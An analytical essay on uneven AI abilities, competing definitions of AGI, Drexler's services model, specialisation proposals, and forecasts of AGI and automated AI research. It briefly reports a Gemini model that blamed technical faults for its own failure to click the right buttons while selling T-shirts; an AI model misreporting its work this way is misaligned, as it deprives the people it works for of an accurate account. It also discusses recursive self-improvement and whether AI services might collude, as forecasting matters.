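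The hours a person needs for a project are a poor measure of how many of its steps depend on earlier ones, which could explain why longer projects in the index aren't harder for AI. Much of a 60-hour animation job, for example, may be fiddly adjustment that a computer can do quickly and redo.

Data is another reason. Mathematicians write down their results and usually their reasoning, whereas the internet contains little about how to handle objects or how a particular office works. In her October 2025 talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner gives the example of a colleague who manages grants at Georgetown University and has to know which of several awkward computer systems to use, which official guidance is out of date, and whom to ask for an exception. None of this is intellectually very hard, but most of it isn't in any document you could give to a model.

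She also learned it over months, and the models Hendrycks and colleagues tested scored zero for storing long-term memories. That matters much less in mathematics, where a problem can often be stated on one page and a model can start each one with no memory of earlier work.

### Whether the weaknesses will last

Toner expects AI to remain uneven, mostly for the reasons above, but she adds two more. Some settings are adversarial, so an AI that deals with the public or an enemy army has to withstand attempts to trick it, while one that helps a scientist doesn't. And many jobs that look purely mental rely on physical presence or long relationships. For example, an event planner can do most of the work online but will do it better after walking round the venue.

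Toner contrasts this with the common expectations that developers will soon build a "drop-in remote worker" that can do everything a person can do online, and that AI will take over AI research and then fix its own remaining faults. She argues that the order in which abilities arrive, and the time between them, could matter a great deal. She doesn't claim that either outcome is impossible, and she accepts that AI may eventually be better than people at most or all things.

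In The Yale Review, Melanie Mitchell argues that models make strange errors because training on text leaves them without a person's understanding of the world. In one example, researchers at Apple added irrelevant details to school arithmetic problems, such as that five of the kiwis somebody had picked were rather small. All the models they tested did substantially worse. Mitchell also warns that models can be right for the wrong reasons. A network that classified pictures of skin lesions had learned to treat a ruler in the picture as a sign of cancer, because doctors often photograph malignant lesions next to one.

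If Mitchell is right, developers may fix one error after another without removing the underlying cause, and new tasks will keep exposing more errors. High scores on public tests would be weak evidence against her, since models may have seen similar questions in training. The Remote Labor Index is less open to this objection because only 10 of its 240 projects are public.

Some of the examples are now out of date, however. Toner described a Gemini model in 2025 that tried to sell T-shirts online and blamed technical faults when it had failed to click the right buttons. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. The economist Alex Imas told Metz that "the valleys in the technology are closing".

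There is also evidence of broad improvement. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI's performance on over 6,000 work tasks. They found that AI mostly improves gradually on many tasks at once, rather than in sudden jumps on a few. But they included only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly do, so their result provides little evidence about the areas where AI is weakest.

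The robot results bear more directly on this. Anthropic says that Fable 5.2 improved even on robot tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. If so, general progress can raise a weak ability that nobody worked on directly, as expected in what Epoch AI calls the deep world. Zvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* quotes an Anthropic employee who predicts that robotics "will fall to the bitter lesson too", referring to the idea that general methods with more computing power eventually beat methods that rely on human expertise. One simulated benchmark isn't much support for such a sweeping prediction.

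The kind of weakness also seems to be changing. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick calls the model "almost" AGI, by which he means as good as most experts at most intellectual work on a computer. He thinks the remaining problems are mainly with taste and judgement. When he asked it for original economic research, it found a good question, suitable data and a clever method, but it wrote 182 pages because it responded to every criticism with another analysis and never cut anything. A course website it made was accurate but so dull that he told it to start again. It fixed such faults within minutes once he pointed them out, but it hadn't noticed them itself.

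This fits Toner's account better than Mitchell's. A model that lacked any real understanding should still make bizarre errors, and Mollick reports few of those. It is hard to give a model a reliable training signal for whether a paper is too long or a website is boring, so one would expect these faults to remain. They may still shrink, since people do rate such things, though slowly and at some expense.

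I think most of the gaps on current tests will probably close soon, with the slowest progress where good feedback is scarce. Extrapolating from Remote Labor Index scores would be a mistake as a way to date this. Hinchcliffe notes that the best score has doubled about every three months, and at that rate it would pass 100%, the maximum score, less than four months after November 2026. Even a perfect score wouldn't show that an AI can find out what a client really wants or respond to feedback halfway through a task, because, as Brand and Burnham point out, each task comes with complete instructions. They expect success on these tests to change office jobs as coding agents have changed programming, with people spending less time producing work and more time planning, delegating and checking it.

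## Proposals to build specialists instead of one general system

When a model does badly at something, its developer usually tries to fix the weakness in the next version. An alternative is to build many systems that are each very good at something, instead of one that does everything. Eric Drexler proposed this in 2019, and a group that includes Yann LeCun did so in 2026, for different reasons. If AI develops as either proposal describes, it could become superhuman across most of society before any single system matches a person in everything.

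### Comprehensive AI Services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) rejects the assumption that very capable AI must be a single agent with its own goals. He pictures a growing collection of services, which are tasks that a system performs for a person or another program, such as translating a document or finding faults in a design. He calls the end point Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS) because the services would eventually cover nearly every task, at a superhuman level.

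The collection is general because some of the services build new ones. Suppose a hospital wants a program that can read a new kind of scan. In Drexler's model, this could happen roughly as follows:

1. One service discusses the request with the hospital and works out how fast and accurate the program must be.
2. Another looks for an existing service that does something similar. Drexler suggests describing every task and service by a long list of numbers, so that a computer can quickly find the closest match.
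3. If nothing is close enough, development services choose a design, gather data and train a new system.
4. Other services test the new system, try to make it fail, and monitor it once it is in use.
5. Its developers combine the data from every hospital that uses it to train the next version.

No system in this process has to be able to do everything. The scan reader can't build other systems and was itself built by services that can't treat patients. Drexler defines general intelligence as an open-ended ability to develop new capabilities, and the collection of services has that ability. He says the "C" in CAIS therefore means much the same as the "G" in AGI.

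Drexler applies the same reasoning to AI research. If AI can eventually do any task that people do, it can do the tasks that make up AI research. Each task it takes over speeds up the work, so progress could become extremely fast without any system rewriting itself. He thinks putting all of AI research inside one self-improving agent, as in the Standard View that Schneider describes, would be harder and have no practical advantage.

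A system with broad knowledge doesn't need broad goals. A translation service might translate better if it had a superhuman understanding of chemistry and history, but a service optimised for fast, accurate translation would use that understanding only to translate.

Drexler also separates learning from competence. People learn on the job, whereas a company can train a system on the combined experience of a million cars and then release a fixed copy that learns nothing more. He considers this an advantage, because the company can test a fixed system thoroughly before releasing it. The models that Hendrycks and colleagues tested are also fixed after release, which is a large part of why they scored zero for storing long-term memories. On Hendrycks and colleagues' view of general intelligence, this is GPT-5's worst deficit.

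### Objections to the services model

Richard Ngo, who discussed the model with Drexler over several months, argues in *Comments on CAIS* (2019) that the more powerful each service is, the harder it is to make safe, but that weak services are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

A unified agent could have an advantage on work whose parts depend on one another. In planning a clinical trial, for example, the right number of patients depends on the biology, the budget and what the regulator will accept. One agent can consider all of these together, while separate services must pass information to each other and may leave out details the others need.

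Drexler argues that human organisations already achieve superhuman things by dividing up the work. A chemical company employs chemists, engineers and accountants, and it would gain little by merging their jobs, because most of what they know is unrelated. Many companies do divide knowledge this way, but largely because nobody has time to learn it all. Drexler thinks similar limits apply to machines, but they seem much looser for a language model, which can train on the textbooks of every field. Dividing the work still saves time, but copies of one general model could each do part of it.

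Ngo thinks limited systems could still matter a great deal. An AI might learn from court documents to imitate lawyers well enough to replace most of them, without understanding the law as people do. If the same happened in most professions, society could change enormously before AI became dangerous in the way safety researchers usually have in mind.

Another worry is that a general agent will emerge from the services by accident, or that somebody will build one out of them. Drexler accepts that both could happen. He expects people to build AGI agents unless others prevent it, partly because so many want to, and he admits that advanced services would make this easier. But he argues that such agents would arrive in a world that already had superhuman services to help contain them.

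He denies, however, that a group of services must behave like one agent. Some services would compete for the same work, and others would criticise their proposals. A fixed program that does one task and stops also can't negotiate a secret agreement with its rivals. The argument is good for services this simple, but weaker for services that keep memories and send each other messages, which may be more useful.

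### How general-purpose models changed the picture

Drexler wrote before large language models were widely useful, and he expected general ability to come from connecting fairly narrow systems. He said it would be surprising if one network design were the best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. Developers now use transformers, the type of network behind language models, for all three tasks, including in the Go program KataGo. He also found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across all human knowledge. Current language models can answer questions about most of it, though they do better on some subjects than others.

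Training costs help to explain why developers have built general models. Suppose it costs $10 million to train a specialist from scratch, while a general model costs $300 million plus $1 million to adapt it to each task. For $n$ tasks, the specialists cost $10n$ million and the general model costs $300 + n$ million, so the general model is cheaper if there are more than 33 tasks. For 100 tasks, the totals are $1 billion and $400 million. These hypothetical figures leave out the cost of running the models, which favours specialists. A small model that only translates is cheaper to run than a huge one that can also answer chemistry questions, so companies might train one large model and then make many small ones from it.

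This difference affects whether it makes sense to speak of a human-level stage in AI progress. If every task needed its own system, AI would spread through the economy one task at a time, and no single system would be broad enough to compare with a person. A general model can become useful for many tasks at around the same time, as Mertens and colleagues found for text-based work, so comparing it with a person makes sense.

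Other parts of Drexler's account have held up well. Companies sell AI as a service, and they mostly release fixed copies of their models. They also use AI for parts of AI research, such as having a model invent and solve practice puzzles for its own further training, without handing the whole process to a self-improving agent. Even an agent that works on a freelance project for 24 hours counts as a service by his definition, because the project has a client and an end.

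But the services model is defined so broadly that it is hard to say what would refute it. A single system that did every job in the world, one request at a time, would fit the definition as well as a million narrow programs would. The 2019 picture was distinctive because its components were narrow, and language models have undermined that part of it the most.

### Superhuman adaptable intelligence

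Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that AGI is the wrong goal even in principle. LeCun is one of the paper's four authors. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. Evolution made people good at what mattered for survival, such as moving around and understanding what they see. They can learn many other things, but often not very well.
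2. A machine that can do everything people can do is therefore not general.
3. No machine with limited resources could be good at literally everything.
4. AI can be extremely useful without being general, and some of the most useful tasks may be ones that people can't do at all.
5. Researchers should therefore aim for AI that quickly learns whatever useful task it is given.

Goldfeder and colleagues call this goal superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI). An SAI can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. It is measured by how fast it learns new skills. This is similar to Chollet's definition of intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues refuse to call the result general and don't want to use people as the benchmark.

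The chess champion Magnus Carlsen is their main example of human limits. He may be the best human player ever, but they say he isn't objectively good at chess, because it is no longer particularly hard to write a program that plays far better. Even at his record rating, Carlsen would have been expected to score only about 2% against the best program of 2020.

This shows that the limit on human chess skill is low, but generality means breadth of ability. Someone who plays a hundred games moderately well is more general than a program that plays one game perfectly. To show that people are narrow, one needs to find tasks they can't learn to do even moderately well.

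Yampolskiy (2020), in *Human ≠ AGI*, gives examples of the limits of human ability. Narrow AI programs can estimate what a person's face looks like from a recording of their voice, or predict from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. Nobody can do either unaided. He also quotes Chollet's example that people are fairly good at finding the shortest route through a set of points, but when asked for the longest, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest point.

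Yampolskiy calls an agent general only if it can learn anything that any other agent can learn. People fail this test, and so would a machine limited to human abilities. Any AGI in this sense would already be superintelligent, so Yampolskiy concludes that the debate about how long it will take to get from AGI to superintelligence is over. But this follows only from his definition, and it doesn't show how long AI will take to get from human-level performance to superintelligence, which is what the debate is about.

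### Hassabis's reply to LeCun

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied to LeCun in December 2025, and Elon Musk publicly agreed with Hassabis. According to Goldfeder and colleagues, Hassabis said LeCun had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence, which Legg and Hutter's formula measures. Hassabis called brains "extremely general" because, like a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any computation), they could learn anything computable with enough time, memory and data. The same reasoning would apply to foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, if they had enough memory.

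Goldfeder and colleagues aren't sure that brains are even approximately Turing machines, but they think it would make little difference if brains were. They argue that people, with limited time, memory and attention, can deal with only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and that people feel general because they can't perceive what they are missing.

They are right that being able to do something in principle may be of very little use in practice. A person with enough paper could work through a chess program by hand. But if a processor does a billion steps per second and the person does one, the person would need about 32 years to do one second of the processor's work.

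LeCun also gives an example, quoted by Yampolskiy, of something a brain probably couldn't learn. Each eye sends signals to the brain through about a million nerve fibres, and neighbouring fibres mostly carry information about neighbouring parts of the scene. If a surgeon connected a baby's fibres to the brain in a random order, all the information would still arrive. But LeCun says the child would never see as well as other people, because the brain is built to expect neighbouring signals to be related. This specialisation makes the brain good at the pictures it actually receives. A simple neural network without this assumption would learn equally well from scrambled and unscrambled pictures, but it would usually need more examples to learn from ordinary pictures than a network designed around neighbouring points.

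The number of possible problems is a less convincing argument that people are narrow. Ten yes-or-no facts about something have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations of answers, which allow $2^{1024}$, or about $10^{308}$, possible rules for sorting them into two groups. People could never learn more than a tiny fraction of these rules. But almost all the rules have no pattern, so any learner would have to memorise them case by case, and nobody would want to do that. An SAI would also be extremely narrow by this standard.

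If we count only problems that have some pattern and some use, human abilities look much broader. People can also build tools for what they can't do themselves. For example, people wrote the chess engine Stockfish, which Magnus Carlsen can't beat, and under Drexler's definition of general intelligence this would count as evidence of human generality.

### What the no-free-lunch theorems imply

Goldfeder and colleagues support their case with the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997 for search and optimisation. Roughly, if every possible problem counts equally, all algorithms do equally well on average. Related results apply to learning.

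A small example shows why. Suppose mushrooms are either red or brown and either spotted or plain, which makes four kinds. Each kind is either edible or poisonous, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible rules for which kinds are edible. A learner finds out whether three of the kinds are edible and has to guess about the fourth, the plain brown ones. Whatever it has seen, exactly two rules fit, and they give opposite answers for the fourth kind. Any learner therefore guesses correctly under exactly eight of the 16 rules, whether it uses a clever method or always says "edible".

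Now suppose that in the real world a single feature, either colour or spots, decides which mushrooms are poisonous. Only four of the 16 rules are then possible:

| | Right answers under the 4 real rules | Right answers under the other 12 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learner that looks for one deciding feature | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Learner that always says "edible" | 2 | 6 | 8 |

The first learner is always right in the real world and does worse only in worlds that don't exist. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, Chollet points out that the theorem assumes all possible problems are equally likely, which isn't true of the problems that matter in our universe. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't assume this either, since it gives simple environments more weight. Their measure may be impractical, but the theorem doesn't rule out one agent scoring better than another on it.

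So the theorems rule out an algorithm that beats every other on all conceivable problems, and they support Goldfeder and colleagues' point that successful learning needs assumptions about the world. They don't rule out a single system that is better than people at everything people care about. They also don't imply that a specialist will beat a generalist on real tasks, because the assumptions that help with one real task may help with most others.

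Yampolskiy claims that an AI could escape the theorems by containing many algorithms and choosing between them. This is wrong if the AI has to choose based on what it observes, because the whole procedure, including the choice, is then a single algorithm to which the theorems still apply. But if someone tells the AI which task it is facing, it can use the right specialist every time. The collection could then match each specialist at its own task, which is close to what Drexler proposed.

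### Whether specialists really do better

Goldfeder and colleagues make the more practical argument that, with limited resources, a system trained only on proteins should do better at proteins than one that must also learn to fold laundry. They cite AlphaFold as an example, and warn of "negative transfer", in which training on one task makes a model worse at another.

Comparing one specialist with a general model is fair for a single important task with a large budget. It is less fair for a thousand tasks, because a society would also have to divide its budget among a thousand specialists. A general model can use what it learns from one task on others. Kearns found that, even after controlling for model size, models that were good at one language or reasoning task tended to be good at the rest. This suggests that learning one such task mostly doesn't harm performance on others, though it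 doesn't rule out negative transfer. GPT-6 Astra, which solved open Erdős problems, is a general model rather than a specialist in mathematics.

Goldfeder and colleagues accept that a single system might match a protein specialist if it contains specialised parts. Many current models work this way, sending each piece of input to a few of their many sub-networks, called experts. Drexler made a similar observation about a translation system whose experts specialised without anyone assigning them topics. But if specialised parts are enough, the argument for specialisation is about how to build a general system, and gives little reason to think that nobody will build one.

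LeCun also expects today's language models to fail at long tasks because they produce text one piece at a time, so the chance that every piece is correct shrinks as the text gets longer. The argument holds only if errors are independent and the model never recovers from one. But a model can recover from errors if it writes a program, runs it and repairs what fails. Goldfeder and colleagues prefer systems with world models, which predict how a situation will develop and use the predictions to plan. They don't claim that SAI requires any particular design.

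Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring adaptability by speed of learning, which has the same problem as overall scores for ability. If one system learns chemistry faster and another learns law faster, which is more adaptable depends on how one combines the learning times and weights the tasks. Goldfeder and colleagues want to count only useful tasks, but they leave others to define usefulness. They criticise OpenAI's definition of AGI because testing it would take an ever-growing list of tasks, but a fair test of adaptability would need a good sample from much the same list.

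### Predictions and recommendations

Drexler says his model is both a description of how AI is developing and advice to continue that way. He predicts that superhuman services will come before powerful AGI agents, and that nobody will need such an agent to get the benefits of general AI. This supports the order claim, because some services would be far better than people at their tasks while others didn't exist yet. It also supports the profile claim for individual systems, since a translation service is nothing like a person.

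Drexler says that a comprehensive, integrated set of services would itself be a general artificial intelligence, so he doesn't predict that AI will skip human-level generality. On the way there, the set would at some point become able to do nearly everything a person can. Whether that counts as reaching AGI depends on whether one treats many connected programs as a single system. Drexler's model also implies little about the level claim, because services could improve slowly for decades, or very fast once they had automated AI research.

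The case for SAI is mostly a recommendation, though Goldfeder and colleagues also predict that competition will favour systems that fit their tasks closely over less accurate or more expensive ones. They see no reason why the most capable AI should have the same mix of abilities as people, which is close to the profile claim. Neither point implies that general systems won't appear. Even if AGI is a bad target, companies may keep aiming at it, or reach it while aiming at something else.

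Even if everyone adopted SAI as the goal, they wouldn't avoid human-level generality. Shanahan defines generality by the range of tasks a system can learn, so a system that can learn to beat people at any task they can do is at least as general as a person. It might not be AGI by definitions that count only what a system can already do. For example, an SAI could spend its first year becoming the world's best chemist and not learn to fold laundry until someone asked. The order claim would then be true during that year, but only because nobody had yet asked it to fold laundry.

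## Forecasts and the milestones they date

Some forecasters in late 2026 expected general AI within a year, and others expected it around 2050. They disagree partly about how fast AI will improve, but they also define the milestone differently. A system that is better at some tasks than others could meet one definition decades before another.

### Two questions on Metaculus

Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, combines its users' predictions into one median date per question. Two of its questions ask about general AI. The user Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, set four tests for the easier one. A single system has to:

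- hold a text conversation well enough to win the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former Turing test competition;
- get 90% on Winograd schemas, sentences in which the reader must work out what a pronoun refers to;
- do as well as the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, working from pictures of the pages;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms, with less than 100 hours of play.

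The harder question, about the "first general AI", also has four tests, which Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces in part. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test with text, images and audio, in which judges ask difficult questions designed to expose it. Given suitable robotic hands and written instructions, it must assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari. It must average at least 90% on a collection of exam questions by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, and solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems at the first attempt.

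In late October 2026 the median forecast was 3 September 2027 for the weakly general system and 8 November 2030 for the general one. Neither set of tests resembles a list of everything people can do. The Turing tests come closest, because a judge can ask about anything. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this makes the conversation the hardest of the four weaker tests, as it is the only one with an opponent. A Turing test also penalises superhuman ability, since a model that can multiply ten-digit numbers instantly must answer as if it couldn't. This makes it the only requirement that resembles Schneider's strict AGI, at least in outward behaviour.

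These medians have moved a lot. The Decoder reported in 2023 that the date for the weaker system was January 2026, about 25 years earlier than the forecast from early 2020. The question was still open after January 2026. In October 2025 the median was October 2027. By June 2026 it was June 2028, and it later moved back to September 2027. The date for the general system has moved more steadily. Rose Hadshar recorded it as 2040 in October 2022, and it had moved to June 2033 by October 2025 and then to 2030.

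Metaculus also has a median forecast of 28 months between weak AGI and superintelligence. Counting from the September 2027 date for weak AGI, superintelligence would arrive in January 2030, ten months before the date for the first general AI. This order makes sense if the superintelligence can lack physical skills, since only the general AI has to assemble the model Ferrari. The order may also be an artifact of the method, because medians from separate questions can't simply be added, and only 357 people answered the question about the gap, compared with about 1,900 for general AI. Metaculus gives a range of 8 to 117 months for the gap, so its forecasters haven't settled whether AI will spend long near the human level.

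### Two surveys of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 whose panel included AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting events. In the survey, AGI means a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The system is compared with professionals' performance in 2025, and it must cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

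The institute asked when most of its panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave an 80% chance that this happens before 2100 and, if it does, a median date of 2050. Superforecasters gave the same probability and a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date assumes that AGI comes this century. Suppose one forecaster held all the median expert views, including an 80% chance that AGI comes this century and, if it does, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 75% chance by 2065. The overall chance of AGI reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%. Drawing a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures puts that at about 2057, so quoting 2050 as the date by which experts think AGI is more likely than not is about seven years too early.

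The panel may be too cautious. When the survey opened, the best AI could complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, with the survey still open, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Underestimating progress on one software benchmark doesn't show that the panel's 2050 forecast for every desk job in the economy is wrong, but it is some reason to doubt it.

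AI Impacts has surveyed a larger group of researchers since 2016. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, AI Impacts carried out the fourth round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, having analysed responses from 1,580 people. They gave a 50% chance that "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people, would exist by 2042. The date was 2061 in the 2016 round and 2047 in the 2023 round. About 10% of those invited responded, and AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, since those companies now publish less at the venues it recruited from.

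In most ways this milestone is harder than the Forecasting Research Institute's. It includes physical work, allows no exceptions, and requires the machine to be cheaper than a person. Yet the researchers put it eight years earlier, even though they answered 16 months before the institute's panel, when AI was much weaker. So definitions can't explain all of the disagreement, and forecasts also depend on who is asked and how.

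In the same survey, AI Impacts also asked when all occupations would be fully automatable. The median answer was 2098, 56 years after the date for all tasks. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation, and the date for occupations shouldn't be later than the date for tasks.

The occupations question is about whether occupations *could* be automated, as the summary of the 2023 round in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) makes clear. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, instead describes it as requiring economic deployment as well as capability. A deployment requirement would explain a long delay, because hospitals and courts might take decades to adopt a machine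 that works. AI Impacts says the reason for the gap is unclear, though differences in definition and framing may contribute. One guess is that "every task" sounds like a statement about technology in general, while "every occupation" makes people look for the hardest job they can think of, perhaps a judge or a priest.

The gap between the two median dates narrowed to 69 years in 2023, but neither date deserves much confidence if replacing "task" with "occupation" can move the median by more than half a century.

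| Milestone | Source and date of forecast | Median date |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | September 2027 |
| First general AI | Metaculus, October 2026 | November 2030 |
| Every task, better and more cheaply | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2042 |
| 90th-percentile professional in every desk occupation | Forecasting Research Institute, spring 2026 | 2050, if before 2100 |
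| Every occupation automatable | AI Impacts, December 2024 | 2098 |

### Why the slowest ability sets the date

If a definition of AGI requires every ability on a list, AGI arrives when the last ability reaches the required level. In the earlier example of an AI with four abilities, the last was learning.

Uncertainty pushes the date back further. If the abilities develop independently, the chance that all of them are ready by a given year is the product of their separate chances. If four tests each have an 80% chance of being passed by 2030, the chance that all four are passed by then is only 41%. For 100 occupations at 99% each, the joint chance is 37%. If the abilities rise together, as the general factor in models' scores suggests, the joint chance is higher, but it cannot exceed the chance for the least likely item. Adding items to the list can therefore delay the date but never bring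 it forward.

So a late date for AGI doesn't necessarily imply slow change. If AI could do nine in ten desk jobs by 2032 but couldn't run a hospital until 2050, AGI would arrive in 2050 by the Forecasting Research Institute's definition, long after most office workers had been forced to find other work. Mertens and colleagues extrapolate recent trends and estimate that by 2030 language models will complete most text-based work tasks with 88% to 97% success. Their standard, "minimally sufficient quality", is far below the 90th percentile of professionals, but meeting it might be enough to change how companies hire.

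A short list can also lead to the opposite mistake, an early date for a system that lacks something important. In early 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd observed in *Do we already have AGI?* that AI was still worse than almost everyone at managing anything that takes more than a couple of days, such as getting a contractor to redecorate a bathroom. None of Metaculus's eight tests takes that long.

Under looser definitions, AGI can count as already achieved. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a Cybernews poll of 103 AI researchers that October. The poll described AGI as a system that performs a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks unlike those it trained on. Of the respondents, 22% said AGI already existed, while 52% said it would take a fundamental breakthrough. Because the description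 requires "a wide range" of tasks rather than every task, each respondent could decide which weaknesses to overlook.

### AI 2027: automating research first

Another kind of forecast starts with AI becoming good at one field rather than at everything. In *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published in April 2025, that field is AI research. The interviewer in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) describes the scenario as a story about the next few years, with numerical forecasts in appendices. In the story, AI becomes good enough at programming to speed up AI research, which produces better AI, which speeds up the research again.

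Kokotajlo and Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, now uses a series of milestones, which Todd lists:

1. An *automated coder* can do all the programming at an AI company. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives a practical test, which is that the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. People may still decide which experiments are worth running.
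2. A *superhuman AI researcher* automates AI research entirely. It therefore needs "research taste", a sense of which ideas are promising, as well as programming skill.
3. A *superintelligent AI researcher* is further ahead of the company's best human researcher than that person is ahead of the median one, by a factor of two.
4. A *top-human-expert-dominating AI* is at least as good as the top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
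5. An *artificial superintelligence* is ahead of the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks by twice the gap between the best people and the median professional.

AGI in the usual sense first appears at the fourth step, after AI has become far better than people at AI research. If events follow this order, the order claim will be true in one of the most consequential fields. Lewis's objection to scales without proper units applies to the third and fifth steps, which both rely on "twice the gap".

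The speed of the sequence depends on an assumed multiplier on research. If the multiplier is 5, a company with AI makes as much progress on its methods in a week as it would have made in five weeks without it. The forecasts behind the 2025 scenario assumed a multiplier of about 5 for a superhuman coder, 25 for a superhuman AI researcher and 250 for a superintelligent one. At 25, a year of ordinary progress takes about two weeks.

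These numbers are partly guesswork. The AI 2027 team asked AI researchers how much faster their work would go if they had many AI helpers but no extra computing power, and most said only somewhat faster. The large multipliers depend on AI choosing experiments better than those researchers do, and on the gains compounding. In the scenario, AI passes the human level in mid-2027 and superintelligence exists by early 2028, which makes it the clearest example of a forecast that accepts the level claim.

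#### How the dates have moved

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, written by one of the team, explains that Kokotajlo thought 2027 was the most likely year for the intelligence explosion, but that his median was 2028 and his colleagues' medians were later. It suggests reading the scenario as roughly the 80th percentile of speed.

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model*, released in December 2025, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the group's old model had, largely because the group assumed that AI would speed up research less before that point. HotNews' *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), relaying a story from The Guardian, gives the new dates as the early 2030s for autonomous coding and 2034 for superintelligence.

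The forecast dates then moved earlier again. In April 2026 Kokotajlo moved his median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August the AI Futures Project reported slightly shorter timelines based on better modelling. The November 2026 update, which *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites, is titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

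Other forecasters shortened their timelines that month, after METR published a report from inside Anthropic. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, TheZvi thinks the updates go in the right direction but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%. He warns against treating superintelligence in 2027 as the default. He adds that much of the news was new only to people who had ignored what the companies were already saying.

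The group deserves credit for revising its forecasts in public and in both directions. But the forecasts have gone from about 2028 to the early 2030s and back to 2027 in 19 months, which suggests that the model's output depends heavily on the most recent evidence.

#### How the predictions have done

The authors have graded the early part of their scenario. According to the blog Second Thoughts, they found that events had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace overall, but the speed-up of AI research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point. The blog says the 65% mostly reflects measures such as benchmark scores and data centre construction. A reply to the post says the leading companies' revenue has since risen above the prediction.

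The 17% is the most important of these numbers because the rest of the scenario depends on research speeding up. Benchmark scores can rise on schedule without making research much faster, in which case there is no intelligence explosion. However, the grading predates the models of late 2026, and in the scenario the speed-up starts small.

### What the companies report

Most of the evidence about automated research comes from the companies trying to automate it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work. The figure is self-reported, and Anthropic used its own models to rate who had led the work.

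OpenAI announced the same month, in *Research acceleration*, that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that, under human direction, can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks the system completed successfully needed human intervention. The company's next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. HotNews reported that when Sam Altman first described that goal in October 2025, he said OpenAI might completely fail to reach it.

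Google has made similar statements with fewer numbers. The Random Archivist's personal blog post *2027* quotes Google co-founder Sergey Brin as saying in October 2026 that the company was "starting to get onto that RSI treadmill". RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. The post also reports that in November OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for AI self-improvement.

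Anthropic has also said that it found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress. This may seem hard to square with a jump from 1% to 26% in six months, but a little arithmetic shows that the two are compatible. If a share $p$ of the work becomes $s$ times as fast and the rest stays the same, the whole project becomes faster by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Even if the 26% took no time, research as a whole would be only $1/0.74$, or about 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace this way, half of the work would have to become instantaneous. The formula leaves out the help AI gives with work that people lead, and research that nobody would otherwise have had time for, so the real speed-up could be larger. But AI leading a quarter of the research does not mean that we are nearly a third of the way to an explosion.

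#### Whether the loop feeds itself

AI can speed up research without causing an intelligence explosion. Suppose each new generation of AI makes research $f$ times as fast as the previous one, while finding the next improvement takes $g$ times as much work because researchers have already found the easier ones. Each generation then takes $g/f$ times as long to build as the one before.

If the first step takes 12 months, then with $f = 2$ and $g = 1.5$ the next three take 9, 6.8 and 5.1 months, and progress keeps accelerating until something else limits it. With $f = 2$ and $g = 2.5$, they take 15, 19 and 23 months, so progress slows down even though AI doubles the speed of research at each step.

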